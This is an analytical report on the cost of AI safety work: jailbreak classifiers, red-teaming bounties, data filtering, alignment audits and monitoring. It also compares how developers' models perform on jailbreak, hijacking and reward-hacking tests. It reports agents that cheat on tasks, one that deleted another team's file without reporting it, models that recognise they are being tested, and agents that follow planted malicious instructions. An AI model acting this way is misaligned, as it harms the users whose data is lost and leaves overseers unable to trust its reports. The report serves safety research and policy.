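With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% without them. But the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is 3,800 more refusals per million requests, most of them probably to users who meant no harm.

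The human testing used an earlier prototype, which refused much more often. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions. That much time would cost between $354,000 and $1.06 million at the $75 to $225 an hour estimated earlier for general and security testers. Anthropic paid bounties instead of wages, so it may have spent far less.

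*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper successor to Anthropic's old classifiers. Attackers had beaten the old ones by scattering a harmful question across a computer program, or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings". The new classifier reads the request and the answer together, which makes these tricks easier to spot but adds 50% to the cost.

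To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing its answer. If ψ is the list of those numbers, the probe estimates the chance of harm as

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

where training sets the weights W and the constant b. This takes very little arithmetic. The separate classifier runs only if the probe's score is high, which happened for about 5.5% of real traffic, and the system then combines the two scores.

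| System | Computing, compared with the old system | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the old system's cost. If the old system added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model, the new one adds about 0.8%. A start-up that spends $20,000 a year running its model would pay about $170 for screening instead of $4,740. The screening bill grows with use but remains a small share of the total.

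The evidence that the cheapest system saves computing is much stronger than the evidence that it is also the safest. Its testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate they would have found about two, so the difference could be chance. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the old system's rate in their table was only 0.073%.

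A smaller developer could train a probe for an open-weight model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 8 billion. The developer has to run the model itself, since paid services don't normally return the internal numbers a probe uses. It also needs labelled examples of attacks and people to find new ones. Testing the new system took 1,736 hours, which would cost about $130,000 at $75 an hour.

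Blocking too much also causes problems. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model answers instead. In one of Anthropic's stress tests with a strong automated attacker, the older model answered about 64% of requests, and every successful prompt injection was against that model. A start-up with only one model would have to refuse flagged requests.

OpenAI goes further for GPT-6 Astra and monitors all traffic in which the model uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions as well as its answers. Reading a 100,000-token task would cost 5 cents with the cheap model and 50 cents with the expensive one. A start-up with 10,000 such tasks a month would pay $500 to $5,000, or less if it checked only a sample.

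### Free safety classifiers

Developers can also download a finished classifier. The table lists some of the main choices and is based on *TRACE* (2026), a safety test for reasoning models.

| Classifier | Parameters | Accepts the developer's own categories | Explains its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | No | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B, 4B or 8B | No | No |
| NemotronGuard | 8B | Yes | No |
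| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | Yes | Yes |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B or 8B | Yes | Yes |

Classifiers can be much smaller than these. *Opir* (2026) describes one with 300 million parameters, though it says such models lose some coverage and accuracy. The paper also covers PolyGuard, which was trained on 17 languages.

A newer or larger classifier isn't always better. *RealGuard* (2026) compares classifiers by F1, a score out of 100 that falls if a classifier misses harmful content or flags harmless content. On harmful requests, Llama Guard 4 scored 65.5 and its smaller predecessor scored 68.8. The paper's own 8B classifier scored 82.8, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard scored higher under a lenient reading of their labels.

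Running a classifier costs little. The *RealGuard* classifier takes about 57 milliseconds per check, so a million checks, run one after another, would take about 16 hours and cost about $32 at $2 per GPU-hour. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, takes 792 milliseconds per check, so a million checks would cost about $440. It also scored slightly lower than RealGuard.

False alarms are harder to predict from these scores. *Exstill* (2026) compares two classifiers that scored within about a point of each other on harmful content, but on another set of prompts, one flagged 9.8% and the other more than twice as many. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard 3 1B and Google's ShieldGemma 2B each blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. A company building a tool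 for doctors should test several classifiers on its own users' questions before choosing one.

Attackers can also download a free classifier and practise evading it in private, so it protects better against ordinary misuse than against a determined expert.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier, and can undo most safety training with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. The work was a collaboration between the non-profit lab EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

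O'Brien and colleagues used a simple program to search each training document for 6,178 technical terms. About 92% of documents had too few matches to need a closer look. The team dropped the other 8% from the main training data. In one version, they used a small classifier in the final training stage to keep the harmless documents.

Running the classifier took only 0.83% as much arithmetic as training the model, but filtering adds a larger share to the rental cost. The whole filtering run used 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training one 6.9-billion-parameter model took 15,632 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, filtering would add about $5,800 to a $31,000 training run, or 18%. But a developer only has to filter a dataset once and can then train many models on it. The research cost much more, with a $476,000 computing contract for all the pretraining runs.

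O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, after removing questions that models could answer without reading them. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered ones 34–35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on dangerous biology, more than ten times as much as earlier defences, and showed no measured loss in unrelated abilities.

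Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it finds through a search tool. None of the defences withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with relevant documents. Because filtering removes knowledge, it is also unlikely to help with problems such as dishonesty or flattery. O'Brien and colleagues tested it only on small models they hadn't tried to make competitive.

A company that trains its own base model can use the published code and should be able to afford filtering. A start-up that adapts an existing model can't remove what the model has already learned. The start-up can either download EleutherAI's filtered models for free and accept much weaker general performance, or wait for someone to release a better filtered model.

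### Alignment audits and interpretability

Before releasing a model, large developers now look for signs that it might deceive users, cheat on tasks or evade supervision. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator model puts the new model into simulated situations, playing the user and inventing the results of the new model's tool use. A judge model then scores the new model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary.

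If the models read 200,000 tokens and wrote 20,000 in each session, all 2,300 sessions would cost about $3,450 at the expensive model's price. Writing the scenarios would cost about $43,000, assuming two an hour at $75 an hour. A developer can reuse the scenarios for later models until they go out of date.

Expert time is harder to replace. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff read hundreds of transcripts, used models to review many more and searched the training records for cheating. Anthropic describes this as "many person-days of expert time". The cost is fixed for each model, but it can recur because developers often test several checkpoints before release.

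Some tests also need a lot of data. To estimate how GPT-6 Astra would behave in real work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees and had the new model redo the last step of each. Another model simulated the tools, and a monitor flagged actions that users would strongly object to. Astra received 34 of these flags and its predecessor 73. With only 1,000 tasks, they would be expected to receive about 0.6 and 1.4, too few to tell the models apart. Even if a model had no failures in 1,000 tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A smaller developer can use this method to look for common problems, but not for very rare ones.

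Large audits also miss problems. Anthropic acknowledges that outside testers caught several recent incidents that its own evaluations missed. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had three days to test Astra. In 41–51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, it said it was being tested. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rate of bad behaviour in its tests as strong evidence about the model's alignment.

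Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a model to try to detect what its written reasoning leaves out. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview assessment, describes internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment during bad actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed none.

Small teams can do simpler versions on open-weight models. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) looked for internal signs that training in reasoning was weakening the safety of 3B and 7B models. The main diagnostics took about two GPU-hours, but the researchers already knew which problem they were looking for. A broad search for unknown problems in a leading model needs specialists who can tell a meaningful pattern from a coincidence, and few start-ups employ them.

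### Feedback from millions of users

Users provide information that a developer can't easily buy, because they ask about their own problems and often notice when an answer is wrong. OpenAI lists information from users among the training data for GPT-5.6, but doesn't explain how it uses that information. It gives more detail about testing. For Astra, it used ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and checked whether the new model repeated them. It also built safety tests from difficult real conversations.

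If 1% of conversations produce a rating, a service with 1,000 conversations a day gets 10 ratings a day, and one with 100 million gets a million. Buying a million comparisons at $5 each would cost $5 million. However, users' ratings are less careful than paid comparisons and may favour answers that are pleasant but wrong.

Public collections of real chatbot conversations are the cheapest substitute. Cunningham and colleagues used one, WildChat, to set their classifiers' thresholds. A small developer can learn from these collections what people ask in general, but not what its own customers need or how they would rate its answers. For a legal assistant, a few dozen lawyers who report every case it invents might be more useful than a large public dataset.

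### Methods by budget

The table sorts methods by what a smaller developer would pay to use them once, including any data or human testing it must buy for its own model. It assumes an 8B model unless it gives another size, $2 per GPU-hour, $5 per human comparison and $75 per hour for general testers. It leaves out staff salaries. Development costs cover finding the recipe or building the data and tools. A developer can avoid these costs if someone has published the recipe, data and tools.

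| Budget | Method | Cost to run | Cost to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | Fine-tuning on written safety rules | About $12 | Hundreds of dollars for the public dataset; OpenAI's cost is unknown |
| | AI labels for 100,000 pairs | $110–$1,100, more with long reasoning | About $15,000 for human labels to check the judge |
| | DPO on 10,000 pairs | About $10 | $135,000 in computing for the Olmo 3 models |
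| | Reinforcement learning with LoRA | $83–$830 | Possibly more than ten times the final run |
| | On-policy distillation | $30–$3,600 | Much higher if the developer must train the teacher |
| | Automated red-teaming | $200–$2,500 | Probably over $1 million for a specially trained attacker |
| | Free safety classifier, per million checks | About $32 | Unpublished |
| | Automated alignment audit | About $3,450 | About $43,000 for scenarios, plus expert review |
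| | Pretraining data filter | About $5,800, if already pretraining | Up to $476,000, including the test models |
| $10,000 to $1 million | Human red-teaming, 400 hours | $30,000–$108,000 | Low, but each new version needs more testing |
| | Full post-training of a 32B model | $50,000–$229,000 | $3.56 million for all four Olmo 3 models |
| | Custom classifier with long human testing | About $130,000, plus 1–24% of the cost of running the model | Unpublished |
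| | Six rounds of 10,000 human comparisons | $300,000 | Extra for discarded early batches |
| Over $1 million | Reinforcement learning for a trillion-parameter model | $2.6 million | Possibly tens of millions |
| | Human comparisons on the scale of Llama 2 | $7 million | Included in the many rounds of buying |
| | Learning from millions of users | Very little per rating | The cost of building a popular product |

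## Observed practice: what smaller developers do and how their models behave

Nine of the sixteen methods in the budget table cost less than $10,000 to run on a small model. A company with tens of millions of dollars can afford those, so if it releases a model with weak safeguards, the reason is probably something other than cost. Evidence on this comes from what developers publish about their own work and from outsiders who gave several companies' models the same tests. The outside tests mostly cover well-known companies that are small only in comparison with OpenAI or Google.

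### What smaller developers disclose

Ai2's disclosures are the easiest to check because the lab released its training data along with its recipe. Anyone can count the safety prompts in Olmo 3's DPO data, which make up about 6% of the total.

Companies' accounts are harder to interpret. Engineering Group, the Italian company behind EngGPT2, gives a single figure for fine-tuning and alignment, so readers can't tell how much of it went to safety. Xiaomi's cost breakdown for MiMo-V2.6 mainly covers capability training. Gnani, the start-up that adapted an Nvidia model, disclosed the language fault in its released version. Outsiders can roughly estimate what these companies spent on computing, but not how much effort they put into safety.

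Better-known developers of open-weight models also leave large gaps in what they publish about safety. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each publish a full safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. They did credit Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and described Z.ai as more transparent than other Chinese developers.

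### Nine companies graded on the same indicators

Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the index, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The overall score is an average on the American grade-point scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table shows three of the six areas. Current harms includes safety benchmarks, privacy and military use. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and bug bounties.

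| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | No |
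| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The three leaders are all rich, but below them the ranking has little to do with money. xAI runs some of the largest computing clusters and scored lower than Z.ai, whose entire research computing cost $216 million in the year to mid-2025. Z.ai and Alibaba also scored better than Meta on current harms. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in about six months while Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and neither company's budget is likely to have changed enough to explain that.

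The grades for risk assessment fit the cost explanation better. Risk assessment includes expert testing and trials of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, which are among the hardest costs to reduce. All four companies that failed it are outside the leading group. But Alibaba is one of the four, and it could certainly afford a few hundred hours of testing. DeepSeek and Mistral also failed on safety frameworks, which mostly take staff time to write.

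The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Answering was one of the indicators, and it also gave the reviewers more information about those companies. The scores therefore partly measure openness, and a company that did good safety work in private would score too low. The institute also campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and some of its indicators, such as military contracts, are unrelated to the cost of alignment training.

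### Government tests of Chinese models

Testing models directly provides evidence even when companies don't answer surveys. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

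The announcement included a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so CAISI was hardly neutral. Still, presentation can't explain a gap as large as the one between 94% and 8%.

DeepSeek could probably have narrowed the gap for very little money. The examples in STAR-1, the public dataset that greatly improved an 8B model's safety scores for about $12 of computing, were generated with DeepSeek's R1 model. If training the full-size R1 on them cost a hundred times as much, it would come to about $1,200, which DeepSeek could have afforded. The STAR-1 tests were different from CAISI's, so the improvement against jailbreaks might have been smaller.

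Safeguards vary among Chinese developers' models. In 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and found it potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and it would help an agent develop software exploits. Z.ai seems to have made more progress on some safeguards than on others. It was able to build a capable model, since CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

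UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported a similar weakness in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. These tests don't show whether American safeguards are better, because the testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure what the models could do.

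### Cheating rates between and within companies

The widest recent comparison of how agents behave is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

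Several results in this table come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), and the others come from the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
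| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 4% and 50%, however, is too large to be chance.

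Google's results are the most informative about cost. With the same access to money, staff and computing, Google made Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%. Flash belongs to an earlier generation, and Google may have spent less on it, but Google could have paid for more work on Flash and either chose not to or didn't know what would help. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, which suggests that a developer can improve quickly once it works on the problem.

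The open-weight models did badly as a group, but at least one of them cheated less than Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, lists models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world and sells the chips that other developers rent, so a lack of computing power probably doesn't explain its poor result.

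Spending more on training can also make cheating worse. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, so if an agent finds a way to pass without doing the work, more training reinforces that behavior. A small developer that stops after DPO avoids this particular problem, but a large RLVR run with poorly built checks may cause it.

A model that does well on one safety benchmark may do badly on another. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated less. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time, apparently when attackers had 15 attempts. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 11.4% of attempts against the same model succeeded, compared with 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra.

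Gray Swan keeps its test items private and pays for the public evaluations itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored its 2025 competition, so they may have had more practice with this style of test than Z.ai or Moonshot. That advantage would come from having money, though it might improve their scores more than their models' behaviour outside the test.

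### What developers name as obstacles

When developers describe what limits them, they mention people at least as often as money. Lambert's remarks on Ai2 were mostly about coordination and experts' time, while Ettinger and colleagues mentioned both time and computing. Gnani traded one kind of quality for another when it released the version with the language fault, and a larger budget would have helped only by paying for more attempts.

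Money does come up in Ahmad and colleagues' account of red-teaming at OpenAI, but this is a rich company's view of poorer ones.

All these people were explaining particular decisions, not answering a survey about obstacles. The Future of Life Institute did send companies 34 questions about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. The answers are useful for learning what companies do, but much less so for learning why they don't do more.

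Even if a survey asked developers directly about obstacles, they would probably overstate a lack of money, because it is a more respectable reason for weak safeguards than a lack of interest. The survey could also ask what they would do with an extra $100,000. A developer that would spend all of it on a larger model has priorities other than safeguards, even if it says testing is too expensive.

### Priorities and customer demand

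Besides cost, the best-supported explanation is that these companies give safety low priority. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and judged that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. They described the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risks. These are the opinions of seven people, but the companies' failure to take even cheap safety measures supports them. For example, DeepSeek hasn't published a safety framework, although CAISI found that its V4 model was only about eight months behind the leading American models in capability.

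Customers give developers little reason to make their models harder to jailbreak. According to CAISI, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, even though the most secure DeepSeek model it tested was easy to jailbreak. Most users never try to jailbreak a model, and someone who wants a cheap coding assistant may not care that others can, because the risk often falls on people who didn't choose the model.

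Business customers may care more, especially if they plan to run agents with access to their own systems. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another index, meant to help organisations choose models. The index came with a list of business risks developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, and the list's supporters include smaller developers such as Nous Research and Prime Intellect. Supporting the list costs almost nothing, but published scores could give these developers a commercial reason to spend more.

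Developers of open-weight models also get less protection for their money. CAISI points out in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who run a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Further training can also remove most refusals. A developer might reasonably decide that a safeguard someone can remove in an afternoon isn't worth much. That reasoning is weaker for ordinary users, who won't remove safeguards, and weaker still for safeguards against cheating and hijacking, since users want protection from both.

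### Different rules about what to refuse

Some apparent weaknesses may reflect what a developer wants its model to do. A company might decide that its model should answer sensitive biology questions because most of the people who ask them are students or researchers. The model would then block fewer of those questions than an American model, as GLM-5.2 did, even if its training worked as intended.

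CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, compared with about 7% in English. Moonshot may have trained the model to follow official positions most closely in the language that matters most to Chinese regulators. If so, the company could afford to shape the model's behaviour when it had a strong reason to. But the model may have picked up much of this tendency in pretraining, at no extra cost, because text written in China already contains those views.

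Norms can't easily explain the DeepSeek result, because CAISI used overtly malicious requests. Testers could separate the two explanations by making the same requests with and without a jailbreak. If a model complies either way, its developer may not have wanted it to refuse. If it refuses until the jailbreak is added, the developer wanted it to refuse but didn't train it well enough to resist the jailbreak.

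Artificial Analysis reduces the problem by testing only harms that almost everyone condemns and by checking that models also answer harmless requests on similar subjects. However, it tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without safety classifiers. This compares risk fairly, because a determined attacker would encounter the models in the same way, but it makes their training hard to compare. Part of a closed model's score may come from a classifier, which a company using the open model could add itself.

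### Skilled staff

A shortage of skilled people is hard to separate from a shortage of money, because a company can usually hire more people if it pays more. Salaries don't look like the obstacle for the mid-sized companies. Ten safety engineers at $200,000 a year would cost $2 million, less than 1% of what Z.ai spent on research computing in a year. It is less clear whether ten such people are available, particularly outside the few cities where the leading labs recruit.

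The same shortage is much more serious for a start-up with two engineers. Fine-tuning a model on written safety rules needs very little computing, but someone has to know the method exists, write the rules and notice if the model starts refusing harmless requests. If that takes one engineer a month, it costs almost $17,000 at the same salary, and cheaper GPUs and labels would barely reduce that amount.

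### Laws that start above a threshold

Several laws place their heaviest safety duties on the largest developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer must then evaluate it and reduce serious risks. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

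An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, reaching the EU threshold would take about 7 million GPU-hours, or $14 million at $2 each, and reaching California's would cost about $140 million. Olmo 3's 32B base model took 1.1 million GPU-hours, roughly a sixth of the EU threshold. Companies that adapt existing models are further below it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company generally counts as the provider of a modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and repeating all of Olmo 3's Instruct post-training would use about 2%.

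A smaller developer can therefore legally skip tests that a larger one has to pay for, and competition gives it a reason to. Such laws do seem to affect what large companies do. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also attributed the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation.

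Mistral does not fit this explanation well. It is based in France, and its largest models are probably above the EU threshold, but it finished last. The index's evidence stops in June 2026, before some of the deadlines, so Mistral may have been waiting for them.

### Comparisons that could isolate cost

These observations can't isolate the effect of cost, because the companies differ in other ways too. The leading developers are richer, but they also employ more safety researchers, sell to more cautious customers, keep their weights private and face stricter laws, any of which could produce better safeguards. Companies also don't publish what they spend on alignment, so nobody can check whether those that spend more get better results. The nine companies the Future of Life Institute assessed don't include the smallest developers, for whom cost is most likely to matter.

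Comparing models built on the same base would rule out pretraining as a cause of differences in their behavior. Meta and Ai2 both post-trained Llama 3.1 405B, and Lambert's estimates suggest that Meta had a far larger budget. Differences in how the two versions handle harmful requests could still come from the teams' skills and aims as well as their budgets.

An experiment could hold those constant too. A team could post-train copies of one open-weight model with safety budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, then test each copy for vulnerability to jailbreaks, unnecessary refusals and cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers suitable tasks for the cheating tests, in which agents can skip a verification step, infer answers from stray information or tamper with the code that evaluates them. The experiment would show how much each budget improves safety, but not why real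 companies don't pay for those improvements.

To answer that, a funder could offer free testing and computing to smaller developers chosen by lottery, then compare the next models from winners and losers. A standard approximation gives the number of developers needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average share of models that pass a safety test, and d is the difference in pass rates the funder wants to be able to detect. If 40% of the losers' models pass and 60% of the winners' do, p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, so each group needs about 100 developers. Giving each winner $30,000 for 400 hours of general red-teaming would cost $3 million, plus computing. The grants would have to be vouchers that developers could spend only on safety work but didn't have to use. If many winners left them unused, cost was probably not what had kept them from doing that work.
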